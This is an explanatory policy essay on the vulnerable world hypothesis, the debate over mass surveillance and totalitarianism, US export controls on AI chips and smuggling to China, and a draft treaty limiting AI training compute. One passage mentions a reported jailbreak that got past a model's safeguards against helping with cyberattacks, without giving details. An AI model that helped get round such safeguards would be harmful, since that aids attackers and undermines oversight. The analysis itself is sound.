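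His main example is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with some glass, a metal object and a battery, without plutonium or enriched uranium. A government could close physics departments, but some of the banned researchers would work out why and tell others. It could confiscate glass and batteries, but enough would remain to destroy many cities.

The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Devastation means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a drop in world output of more than 50% lasting over a decade. Today 15% would be more than 1.2 billion people, which as a share of population is more than twice the combined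 toll of both world wars and the 1918 influenza.

The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world today. States cannot reliably stop every individual or small group from doing things that over 99% of people strongly oppose. No mechanism reliably solves the gravest problems between states. People's motives vary widely, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

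| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction | Bombs made from glass, metal and a battery | Close policing of everyone |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do so | A nuclear first strike that the victim cannot answer | Strong global governance |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from doing slight damage that adds up | Global warming of 15 or 20°C | Rules that every state must enforce |
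| 0 | A technology has a hidden flaw, and even well-coordinated developers go ahead | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | More caution, with limited effect |

The case for watching individuals rests mainly on Type 1, where ordinary enforcement would achieve little. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people, a billion or everyone, so the number of attackers needed for devastation could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving the number of attackers reduces it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude, so if the uncertainty spans three to six orders, the outcome changes in only 5 to 10% of cases. By the same reasoning, stopping nine attackers in ten would cut the risk by a sixth to a third, whereas it would cut harm by 90% if harm were proportional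 to the number of attackers.

Bostrom leaves open whether the urn contains a black ball, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it does not.

### The high-tech panopticon

To show what close policing might look like, Bostrom describes a "high-tech panopticon", named after Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which one guard could watch every inmate. In it, everyone wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with microphones and with cameras facing in all directions. AI software interprets the recordings as they arrive. If it detects something suspicious, a "freedom officer" watches the feed and can question the wearer or send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them. The system blurs intimate body parts, and both software and human supervisors check the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names as a reminder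 of how else a government might use the system.

Bostrom calculates that the system would cost less than 1% of world output if the price fell to about $140 per person a year. For the present population, that is nearly $1.2 trillion a year. He does not derive the $140 or predict that the price will fall that far. But storage and image recognition have become much cheaper since he wrote, so cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

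Without universal monitoring, a frightened government might lock people up on suspicion instead. Bostrom thinks that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. He also finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. At one in a million, there would be about 8,300 plotters and 830,000 innocent prisoners.

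A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but there might be only hours or days of warning that it was needed, for instance if a blogger worked out how to misuse a newly published experiment. Bostrom therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving it mostly unused. He acknowledges that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", because a later government could switch the system on and use it for oppression. Requiring several independent bodies to consent before the system can operate might guard against this, but he leaves open how well that would work.

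### What Bostrom recommends

Bostrom suggests having a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories would not need their own machines. This measure is separate from the panopticon and much more limited, and it does not require watching everyone on earth. Critics often treat the panopticon as Bostrom's plan, however, and Borders's *The Paradox of Turnkey Totalitarianism* says he would have the companies supply dangerous materials once a worldwide surveillance regime is in place.

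Bostrom argues that if an invention allows individuals to kill hundreds of millions of people with readily available materials, civilisation needs real-time surveillance everywhere to deal with it. This gives a pro tanto reason for more surveillance and stronger global governance, meaning a reason in favour that other reasons may outweigh. Its strength is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Bostrom does not say whether it outweighs the drawbacks, which he discusses only briefly because he thinks they are well known. He is partly to blame for the confusion about his position, since his policy summary stresses the need for surveillance and leaves out the pro tanto qualification.

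His practical advice is modest. Governments could start with background checks in some biology laboratories, stricter checks on people who buy biological supplies, and a stronger Biological Weapons Convention. Researchers could avoid work that makes weapons easier to build, such as enriching uranium with lasers, and speed up protective work such as monitoring disease outbreaks. He rejects Joy's relinquishment in its general form because he thinks ending all invention would itself be a catastrophe. He also warns that limited measures protect against only some dangers, and perhaps only for a while.

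A more troubling part of his analysis, which gets less attention, is that the hypothesis requires control to be effective but not legitimate. He writes that one superpower could meet this requirement if it became so dominant that it could impose controls on everyone else in an emergency.

### Huemer's case for tyranny

The philosopher Michael Huemer, who is sympathetic to libertarianism, reached a firmer conclusion in *The Case for Tyranny* (2020). He argues that technology keeps getting more powerful and cheaper to use, and that people can use almost all of it for harm. If this continues, a single person will eventually be able to destroy everything at little cost, and at least one of 8 billion people would do it. Huemer is nearly certain that humanity would then be gone within a year.

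Huemer doubts that gentler remedies would be enough. Strict control of a few technologies has worked for nuclear weapons, but many more dangerous technologies may appear, and nobody may foresee them. He argues that defence usually loses because destruction is cheaper. By his account, the American defence secretary Robert McNamara told the Soviets during the Cold War that if they built a missile shield, the United States would build more missiles. The option Huemer sees left is to monitor everyone closely, especially government officials. The title exaggerates his position, since he does not defend censorship or prison camps, and he ends by asking readers for a better idea.

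One reader suggested monitoring dangerous machines instead of people, much as George Church had proposed for DNA synthesisers. Huemer replied that people would disable the monitoring software. Others objected that states are the greater danger. He answered that a government with a doomsday technology would still be far safer than 8 billion individuals with it, because hardly any large group wants humanity to die out. But government decisions are not always made by a large group. Huemer complains in the same essay that the American president has the authority to launch a nuclear first strike at any time.

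The forecast is the weakest part of Huemer's argument. Eighty years after Hiroshima, building an atomic bomb still takes the resources of a state, and Aum Shinrikyo, despite its money and scientists, did not come close to killing on the scale of an army. Biology fits his forecast better, because the equipment is becoming cheaper and a germ can spread by itself. But if the danger is limited to a few such fields, governments can control those fields without watching everybody.

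### Tabarrok's objections

The most detailed reply to Bostrom is a 2022 essay by Maxwell Tabarrok, son of the economist Alex Tabarrok. The essay sets aside freedom and happiness, considers only the risk of catastrophe, and argues that a global surveillance state would probably increase that risk.

Tabarrok argues that a state would have to stay in power for centuries to prevent dangerous inventions for that long, and so it would crush dissent and blame scapegoats. It would also hold back technology in general, because new industries create rivals to those in power, much as merchants once rivalled Europe's landowners. He expects at least 15% of people to resent such a regime strongly, so killing dissenters could by itself come close to Bostrom's threshold for devastation.

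The claim about killing is weak. China's famine, the largest item in Rummel's revised count, killed at most about 1.5% of the world's population, and a government that sees everything can stop most rebels without killing them. The claim about stagnation is more convincing, because officials with the power to forbid dangerous research could easily call any threatening innovation dangerous.

Tabarrok's strongest point is that nothing would keep a world state aimed at reducing risk. Bostrom writes that under effective global governance, the problem of states using such a weapon has a trivial solution, which is to forbid it. Tabarrok replies that governments often have the power to solve a problem and use it to make things worse. Many subsidise fossil fuels and farming despite the damage, because a few people gain a lot and everyone else loses a little. One critic of the essay noted that calling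 a solution trivial is not the same as predicting that a state will adopt it. That is a fair reading of Bostrom, but it does not provide a safeguard. Borders similarly complains that "there is currently no way to regulate the regulators". This is too sweeping for today's governments, which face courts, elections and foreign rivals, but a world state would have no foreign rivals.

Several readers objected, correctly, that Bostrom acknowledges the danger of totalitarianism. He writes that if a harmful ideology captured a world government, "it could be game over for political progress". In a note, he treats rulers who devastate their own populations as a special case of Type 2a. He and Tabarrok therefore disagree mainly about the size of the danger, which Bostrom does not try to measure.

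Tabarrok argues that a world state would also have reasons to develop dangerous weapons itself. Bostrom suggests that a global authority might keep a nuclear arsenal to deter anyone from rebuilding one. The Soviet germ-weapons programme shows that states responsible for upholding a treaty sometimes want the weapons it forbids. But the Soviet Union had foreign enemies, while a world state would need such weapons only against its own subjects, so the objection holds only in part.

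Tabarrok also argues that a ban mainly stops those who obey the law. If governments banned laser enrichment, companies such as General Electric and Hitachi would stop, while North Korea might not. This is a good objection to a weak ban, but worldwide surveillance would by design cover North Korea too. Even a weaker ban can be effective, though. The ozone treaty cut the use of CFCs enormously although some firms cheated.

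Finally, Tabarrok hopes that other inventions will act as antidotes. Vaccines, protective equipment or stronger immune systems could counter an engineered germ. He assumes that every black ball has an antidote, and argues that developing many technologies at once makes a black ball less likely to arrive without one.

Drawing balls faster helps only modestly unless people draw a large part of the urn at once. Suppose an urn of 100 balls contains one black ball and its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, the black ball comes out before the antidote half the time. If they draw ten at a time, it comes out in an earlier handful than the antidote about 45% of the time, and if they draw fifty at a time, about 25%. Tabarrok's argument about speed is better. If an antidote is twenty years behind the danger, doubling the pace of invention cuts the wait to ten years.

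Critics replied that a defence, once invented, still has to be deployed everywhere in time. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, within days of the publication of the virus's genetic code, but regulators did not authorise it until that December, and most of the world waited longer. With a much deadlier virus, that delay could destroy civilisation. Tabarrok answered that a true antidote must by definition be cheap and powerful enough to work in time. But by that definition, it is a large assumption that every danger has an antidote. Bostrom's Type 1 also rests on an assumption, that defences are not enough, so the two men disagree partly because they start from different assumptions.

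The most useful reply is that oversight can be limited to one field or to a dangerous period, and does not need a world government. Tabarrok doubts that a state would give temporary powers back, and he has a point, since somebody must be able to end an emergency power. He objects much less to limiting oversight by field. He accepts that agreements and monitoring have restrained nuclear weapons and that moderate policing of a few risky technologies could help, so he and Bostrom are closer on this question than their dispute suggests.

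### How likely is permanent totalitarianism?

Totalitarian governments control nearly every part of their subjects' lives, and so far none has lasted much beyond a human lifetime. Bryan Caplan bases his argument that a world government could outlast earlier dictatorships on the problem of succession, which he described on Econlib (2005). A regime lasts only if its next leaders still believe in it. But while freer countries exist, it has to either expose those future leaders to outside influences or fall dangerously behind its rivals.

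Caplan (2008), in *The totalitarian threat*, estimated a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government will emerge within a thousand years and then last for at least a thousand years. His estimate is 0.1% if the number of countries does not fall and 25% if it falls to one. He called these figures guesswork, and in a post on Econlib (2008) he said he had never lost a night's sleep over the idea that campaigns against global threats might end in totalitarianism. But he warned that uniting the world against such threats might be more dangerous than the threats themselves.

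An early version of 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, from a group that gives career advice, called the risk "much lower" than 5%, because most long-lasting regimes would not be truly perpetual. Caplan's estimate requires only a thousand years, so the two do not describe quite the same event. In 2024 the group's author, Stephen Clare, attempted a calculation with three inputs: a 10% chance that an AI system gives whoever controls it a decisive edge, a 3% chance that the state that first has it is or becomes totalitarian, and a 1% chance that this state can then make its rule permanent. The product is

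0.10 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 0.00003,

which is 0.003%, or about 1 in 33,000. Doubling any input doubles the result. The table raises each input in turn to an even chance.

| Decisive edge | Totalitarian state | Permanent rule | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 1% | 0.003% | 1 in 33,000 |
| **50%** | 3% | 1% | 0.015% | 1 in 6,700 |
| 10% | **50%** | 1% | 0.05% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 10% | 3% | **50%** | 0.15% | 1 in 670 |

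The last input could rise the most and has the least evidence behind it, because no government has yet had AI that could handle its surveillance, policing and planning indefinitely. One reader asked how anyone could justify the 1%, and whether a democracy or a company might get the technology first and turn totalitarian later. Clare's second input covers a state that changes in this way, but not a company.

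Althaus, who studies the risks from malevolent leaders, also thought the result was too low. Clare had argued that most other countries would have strong reasons to resist a totalitarian superpower. Althaus answered that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the 1940s, and guessed that autocracies now control 20 to 25% of the world economy. He thought there was perhaps more than a 1% chance that a fanatical regime would permanently control a significant part of humanity's future. This is a broader event than control of the whole world, which explains some of the gap between the two estimates.

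80,000 Hours revised the article after receiving feedback. Its newer estimate, which covers roughly the next century, combines a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible, a 25% chance that someone attempts it and a 5% chance that the attempt succeeds, for a total of about 0.3%. This is a hundred times the earlier figure, although the world had not changed that much. Caplan's 5%, spread evenly over ten centuries, is about 0.5% a century, which is fairly close to the newer estimate. The agreement means little, because both estimates are guesses and the newer one also counts a regime that permanently rules only one large country.

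Caplan's conditional figures matter more for Bostrom's proposal, because they compare a world of many countries with a world of one. Between the two, the chance of a thousand years of tyranny rises from 0.1% to 25%. If such tyranny would be as bad as the catastrophe a world state is meant to prevent, and a world state would prevent four in five such catastrophes, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of catastrophe without it were above about 31%. Huemer would put that chance near 100% and accept a world state, while someone who put it at 10% should reject one.

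The threshold could be lower if countries united voluntarily, since Caplan's 25% also covers a world united by conquest. It should be higher if the catastrophe only just meets Bostrom's definition, because survivors could rebuild after losing 15% of the population. Checks on laboratories and DNA orders don't change the number of countries, so by Caplan's reasoning they should add very little to the risk of tyranny.

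## United States export controls on AI chips and models

Since October 2022 the United States has required a licence to send its most advanced AI chips to China, and for most of that time it has refused nearly all applications. Unlike the ozone and chemical weapons treaties, the licence requirement is one country's law. China never agreed to it, no international body inspects the buyers, and selling a restricted chip inside China is legal. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules and has to enforce them abroad.

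BIS has some power abroad because almost every advanced AI chip depends on American technology. Nvidia, the largest supplier, designs its chips in California, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them partly with American machines. American export law applies to such chips wherever they go, so a Malaysian company breaks it by reselling a restricted Nvidia server to a buyer in Shanghai without a licence. The Netherlands and Japan also limit exports of chip-making machines, which makes it harder for China to produce equally good chips itself.

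### How the rules on China changed

The 2022 rule set limits on a chip's speed and on how fast it exchanges data with other chips. Nvidia soon offered Chinese buyers versions of its chips that were just inside the limits. The Commerce Department tightened the rule in October 2023, and Nvidia designed another legal chip, the H20. China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, with the combined computing power of about 220,000 H100s, according to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. The department restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. China then restricted H20 imports itself.

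In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a much better chip, in return for 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 BIS began considering licences for it case by case. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) point out in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* that Beijing discouraged Chinese laboratories from buying the H200, although it outperforms the Chinese chips available to them. They see this as a way of steering demand towards Chinese chipmakers. Nvidia nevertheless sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the same Hopper family in a single quarter of 2026. Betz (2026) reports in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* that the company had stopped shipping them by November.

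### How much gets through

Open records directly show very little smuggling. C4ADS, a Washington research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and institutes bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million in about six months. It also found 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million over three years (C4ADS, 2026). The much larger totals in the press come from court papers, journalists' investigations and statistical models.

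Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought AI chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China by the end of 2025 (90% range: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The middle figure would be about a third of China's AI computing power and 3% of the world's. The smuggled share of China's computing power would be about a fifth at the low end of the range and well over half at the high end.

Epoch AI reached this estimate by two routes. One starts outside China, with chips that left the legal supply chain. Public allegations from 2024 and 2025 add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts them for false reports and for chips that may never have reached China, then divides by the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists have detected:

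smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that is true and arrived ÷ share detected.

Nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have detected. Epoch AI uses a middle guess of about 25%, which draws on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 60 or 80%. The median estimate by this method is 530,000 H100-equivalents, so the detected amount must be roughly 130,000 after the discounts. That amount would imply a total of 1.3 million if investigators had detected only 10% of the smuggling, and about 160,000 if they had detected 80%.

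Two cases supply nearly nine tenths of the alleged chips. Servers made by the California company Super Micro account for 141,000 H100-equivalents, and the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed accounts for 111,000. The Megaspeed figure is based on 50,000 missing Nvidia processors. The company imported at least 136,000, and Nvidia could account for about 86,000 in Megaspeed's data centres. Epoch AI allows for the possibility that none of the missing processors went to China. It also treated the two cases as separate, but prosecutors have since connected them, so it may have counted some chips twice.

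The other method starts with dealers in China, who advertise restricted chips fairly openly. It multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells, then adds an allowance for buyers who arrange their own smuggling. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes there were between 38 and 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Near the middle of those ranges, 75 dealers selling 1,600 chips each would account for 120,000 chips. If dealers handle 82% of the trade, all smuggling comes to about 146,000. However, dealers may exaggerate their stock, and a server offered by two brokers may be counted twice. Because the method multiplies two very uncertain numbers, its estimate for the two years together ranges from 230,000 to 2.3 million H100-equivalents.

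Epoch AI then averaged the two results, which it acknowledges narrows the range and raises the median. Both calculations also use some of the same cases, so the real uncertainty is probably wider than the published range.

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, had earlier estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024 alone. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) extrapolates from known cases in two channels: shell companies that buy modest numbers of chips from resellers, and real cloud companies abroad that buy in bulk and pass some on. As a rough check, CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, but it called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's estimate for 2024 is similar, but its assumptions about dealers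 came largely from CNAS, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The newsletter ChinaTalk also used the CNAS figure to project a total for 2025.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in September 2026, checks for smuggling using customs records instead of cases or dealers. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would explain the gap well, because a smuggler has to deceive Malaysian officials about the cargo but has little reason to deceive Chinese ones. At the value per chip in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. But two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and not every server contains AI chips.

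| Estimate | What it covers | Middle figure | 90% range | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips, 2024 | 140,000 | about 20,000 to 800,000 | Extrapolates from few cases |
| Epoch AI | Chips, 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 | Borrows assumptions from CNAS |
| ChinaTalk | H100-equivalents to end of 2025 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million | Projects the CNAS figure forward |
| Epoch AI | H100-equivalents to end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million | Unknown detection rate |
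| Epoch AI, trade data | Servers through Malaysia, 2024–2025 | $3.2 billion | – | Customs records may differ innocently |

Even Nvidia no longer disputes that smuggling happens. In May 2025 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". On 3 December 2026 he told a Senate committee that, regretfully, he did believe smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips (both statements cited in Caro, 2026, *The question Nvidia was built not to ask*).

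### The prosecutions and the agency behind them

The largest case became public in March 2026. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, Super Micro's co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw and two other men directed a company in Southeast Asia to order about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say that many of the servers went on to China, including at least $510 million worth within a few weeks in the spring of 2025. They allege that the conspirators falsified paperwork, disguised shipments and showed thousands of dummy servers to the manufacturer's auditors and later to American government inspectors.

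Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Of the other two, the contractor Ting-Wei Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October (AsiaOne, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, 2026), and the third is a fugitive. On 8 December the U.S. Department of Justice announced a further defendant, the Chinese businessman Shuwei Shao, who is also at large (*Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology*, 2026). He allegedly financed servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China. The indictment links Shao's electronics company to the Chinese military (The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology*, 2026). Prosecutors have charged neither Super Micro, which blames "three rogue individuals", nor Megaspeed, which says its business is lawful. The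 Commerce Department had put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November, so American companies need a licence to sell it technology (Bonifacic, *Commerce Department adds Megaspeed to trade blacklist*, 2026).

Other cases are smaller. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes three more arrests in the United States in March 2026, over an order for 750 servers worth about $170 million. Taiwan charged nine people in August, including one from Nvidia and two from Super Micro, according to ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026).

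Other governments' help matters because American agents cannot search a warehouse in Taiwan or Malaysia on their own authority. Malaysia has required permits for exports of advanced American AI chips since July 2025 (Bloomberg Government, *Malaysia Controls AI Chip Exports as US Targets China Smuggling*, 2025). In June 2026, its customs officers seized 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Next Web's *Malaysia intercepts $13M AI chip shipment bound for re-export* (2026).

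BIS is very small for its task. It has between 500 and 600 staff, who also handle many other export controls, including those on aircraft parts and trade with Russia. CNAS puts the bureau's 2025 budget at $191 million, of which about $55 million went to enforcement. The servers in the Super Micro case cost about 45 times that enforcement spending. The White House asked Congress for $313 million for 2026, and CNAS argued that extra fines would probably repay the increase. CNAS also recommended software that lets a chip's owner prove that the chip is not in China. Some treaty proposals extend this idea to a register of all advanced chips.

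The people accused of breaking the controls so far are mostly traders and company employees, as with CFC-11. But China had a reason to help enforce the CFC-11 ban because it had signed the ozone treaty, and it has no such reason to help enforce an American rule designed to hold it back. Some of the buyers C4ADS found also have ties to China's defence industry.

### Chinese chips, rented chips and copied answers

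The controls have moved much of the Chinese market to domestic suppliers. Nvidia's share of China's market for AI servers fell from about 95% in 2022 to 55% in 2025, when Chinese companies had 41% (Mills 2026, *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*). But the controls have also kept that market small. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. It estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. CNAS identified 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, of which only two had been trained on Chinese chips.

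Renting chips abroad has probably helped Chinese developers more than smuggling has, and it has generally been legal. In 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese engineers were carrying hard drives full of training data to Malaysia and using servers there (OECD, *Chinese AI Firms Evade US Chip Ban by Training Models Abroad*, 2025). Grunewald estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips together provide almost half of the computing power available to China (*What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, 2026).

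In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule to restrict renting, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that from mid-February 2027, exporters will need a licence to send advanced chips to overseas data centres that provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies. The rule may just move the renting again. CBS News' *2 California companies are buying Nvidia's most advanced chips* reports that at least two of Nvidia's customers inside the United States have Chinese owners. Still, rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones, because the owner can cut a customer off.

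Chinese developers can also save computing power by training a model on a stronger model's answers, a method called distillation. In February 2026 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, accused three Chinese firms of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Chip controls cannot prevent distillation, and they make it more attractive because the answers cost less than the computing power needed to learn the same things independently.

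The best Chinese models now trail the best American ones by months rather than years, a much smaller gap than in computing power. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that the controls helped narrow the gap between models by forcing Chinese companies to build cheaper, self-sufficient and openly available systems. They cite OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, where Chinese open models handled less than 2% of traffic in late 2024 and about 61% of usage among the top models in 2026.

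These figures show that Chinese models are popular, but price affects popularity as much as quality does, and OpenRouter's customers are not typical of all users. The figures also don't show what Chinese companies would have achieved with more chips. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. Scarcity probably encouraged efficient methods, but DeepSeek published many of its own, so American companies with far more chips could use them too.

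### The order to withdraw two models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used its export powers to order Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. BIS cited a possible "jailbreak", a way of getting past the safeguards that stop a model from helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models for everyone. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, after the department reversed its decision.

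Graylin and Rosenwasser call this the first use of American export controls on an AI model instead of the chips used to train it. A rule issued in January 2025 would have restricted exports of the most capable closed models, but the Trump administration dropped it before companies had to comply.

Rivals presented themselves as safer suppliers. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run, and advertised it as available across borders. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. The Japanese laboratory Sakana promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser say that none of this was coincidence. The advertising may have been a response to the order, but the products would have appeared anyway, because training a leading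 model takes much longer than a few days. Lasting damage is more likely to come from foreign governments and companies now knowing that they can lose access to an American model without notice.

They also say that the ban cut most engineers at American laboratories off from their own models, since up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. This overstates the effect, because many of those people are American citizens or permanent residents. But an order that excluded even a fifth of a laboratory's engineers could make it harder to repair the fault that prompted the order.

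The order came ten days after Trump had signed an executive order on testing new models. The executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release, and it expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But after the action against Anthropic, OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System", an analysis published by *Lawfare* in October, argued that the result was licensing in practice. A company can hardly treat a request as voluntary when it comes from an official who can take its main product off the market the same evening.

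Licensing itself has support within the industry. In an essay that June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed compulsory testing before release and government power to block unsafe models, based on the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration invoked exactly this authority days later. But a drug regulator works from published standards and companies can challenge its decisions in court, whereas export-control law exempts most decisions from the usual public-comment requirements and from much of the usual court review. In November, *The Information* reported that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework.

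This is a real but mild example of the objection to powerful enforcers. Officials used a law written for shipments of goods to act against a danger that may have been genuine, and outsiders could not judge whether they were right. The officials lifted the order within three weeks, though neither the executive order nor export-control law required them to.

### Failure or costly partial success

Whether the chip controls have worked depends on how much computing power China would have without them, and smuggling totals don't measure that. Before the controls, China accounted for 20 to 25% of Nvidia's data-centre sales. Epoch AI's figures imply that at the end of 2025 the world had about 22 million H100-equivalents and China had about 1.9 million, including smuggled chips. If China's share of the world total had matched its old share of Nvidia's sales, it would have had very roughly 4.4 to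 5.5 million.

The real effect is probably smaller, because American companies began buying enormous numbers of chips in 2023, which would have reduced China's share anyway. If that share had fallen to 15%, China would still have had 3.3 million. On these assumptions, the controls removed about 45 to 65% of the computing power China would otherwise have had, even counting smuggled chips. By the break-even condition, they would have backfired only if they had made each remaining chip roughly two to three times as useful to Chinese developers. Better methods may well have made chips that much more useful since 2022, but most of these methods would have spread without the controls.

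Prices support the same conclusion, though less clearly. Smuggled servers can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, so a laboratory with a fixed budget can buy only half to two thirds as many, which is consistent with the price model for drugs. But the *Financial Times* reported in September 2024 that Nvidia chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States, which is hard to reconcile with a severe shortage at that time.

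The controls seem to have partly succeeded in limiting China's computing power, despite the leaks. They have done much less to hold back Chinese models, and almost nothing to stop a military laboratory that needs only a few dozen chips. Their drawbacks include a charge of up to $5.5 billion that Nvidia announced when the H20 restrictions began, a profitable smuggling trade and a protected home market for Huawei.

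Leaks may matter more in future. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. China would then depend on imported and rented chips for most of its growth in computing power, and an agency with a few hundred staff would have to police a much more valuable trade.

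## Proposed treaties to halt or jointly oversee the most capable AI

China has no reason to help enforce the American chip controls, but it would have one under a treaty that both countries wanted to keep. The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), whose founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, expects AI much smarter than people to kill everyone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen treaty articles meant to stop anyone from building such a system until researchers can do it safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. Until then, people could go on using most existing models.

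### What the draft would forbid

The draft measures a training run by the number of arithmetic operations the computers perform.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only with approved methods, after inspectors have reviewed the code and data |
| Above 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Above 10²³, if the model is older than the treaty | Further training forbidden |

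The upper limit is deliberately low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit. Scher and colleagues would rather restrict what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training it.

To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared building. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and register the type, number and location of the chips, with serial numbers where possible. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Owners would keep their chips, though some would have to move them.

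Chips are easier to account for than plutonium in solution, because inspectors can count them. But the same chip can do both legal and illegal work, so inspectors also have to check what it is computing. The draft suggests using cameras, measuring power use and repeating some of the declared work to see whether the results match. With the methods of 2025, training needed much faster connections between chips than running a finished model did, so inspectors could restrict training by requiring slow cables. If they still could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

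The limits on research have the least precedent. The draft would restrict work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, the design of faster chips, and methods for training a model across many small sites. Medical AI and other narrow applications would stay legal. American and Chinese officials would interview researchers, and auditors would work on site at some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ around 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The nearest legal model is an American law of 1946 that treats ideas about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone has them. The Supreme Court has never decided whether that law is constitutional.

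### Two governments with vetoes

An Executive Council would run the treaty, with the United States and China as its only members at first. Either country could veto the technical staff's decisions. Inspectors from both would have to approve every medium-sized training run in writing, so an Indian or French company would need both countries' approval. The two countries could also amend the treaty for all its members without asking the others.

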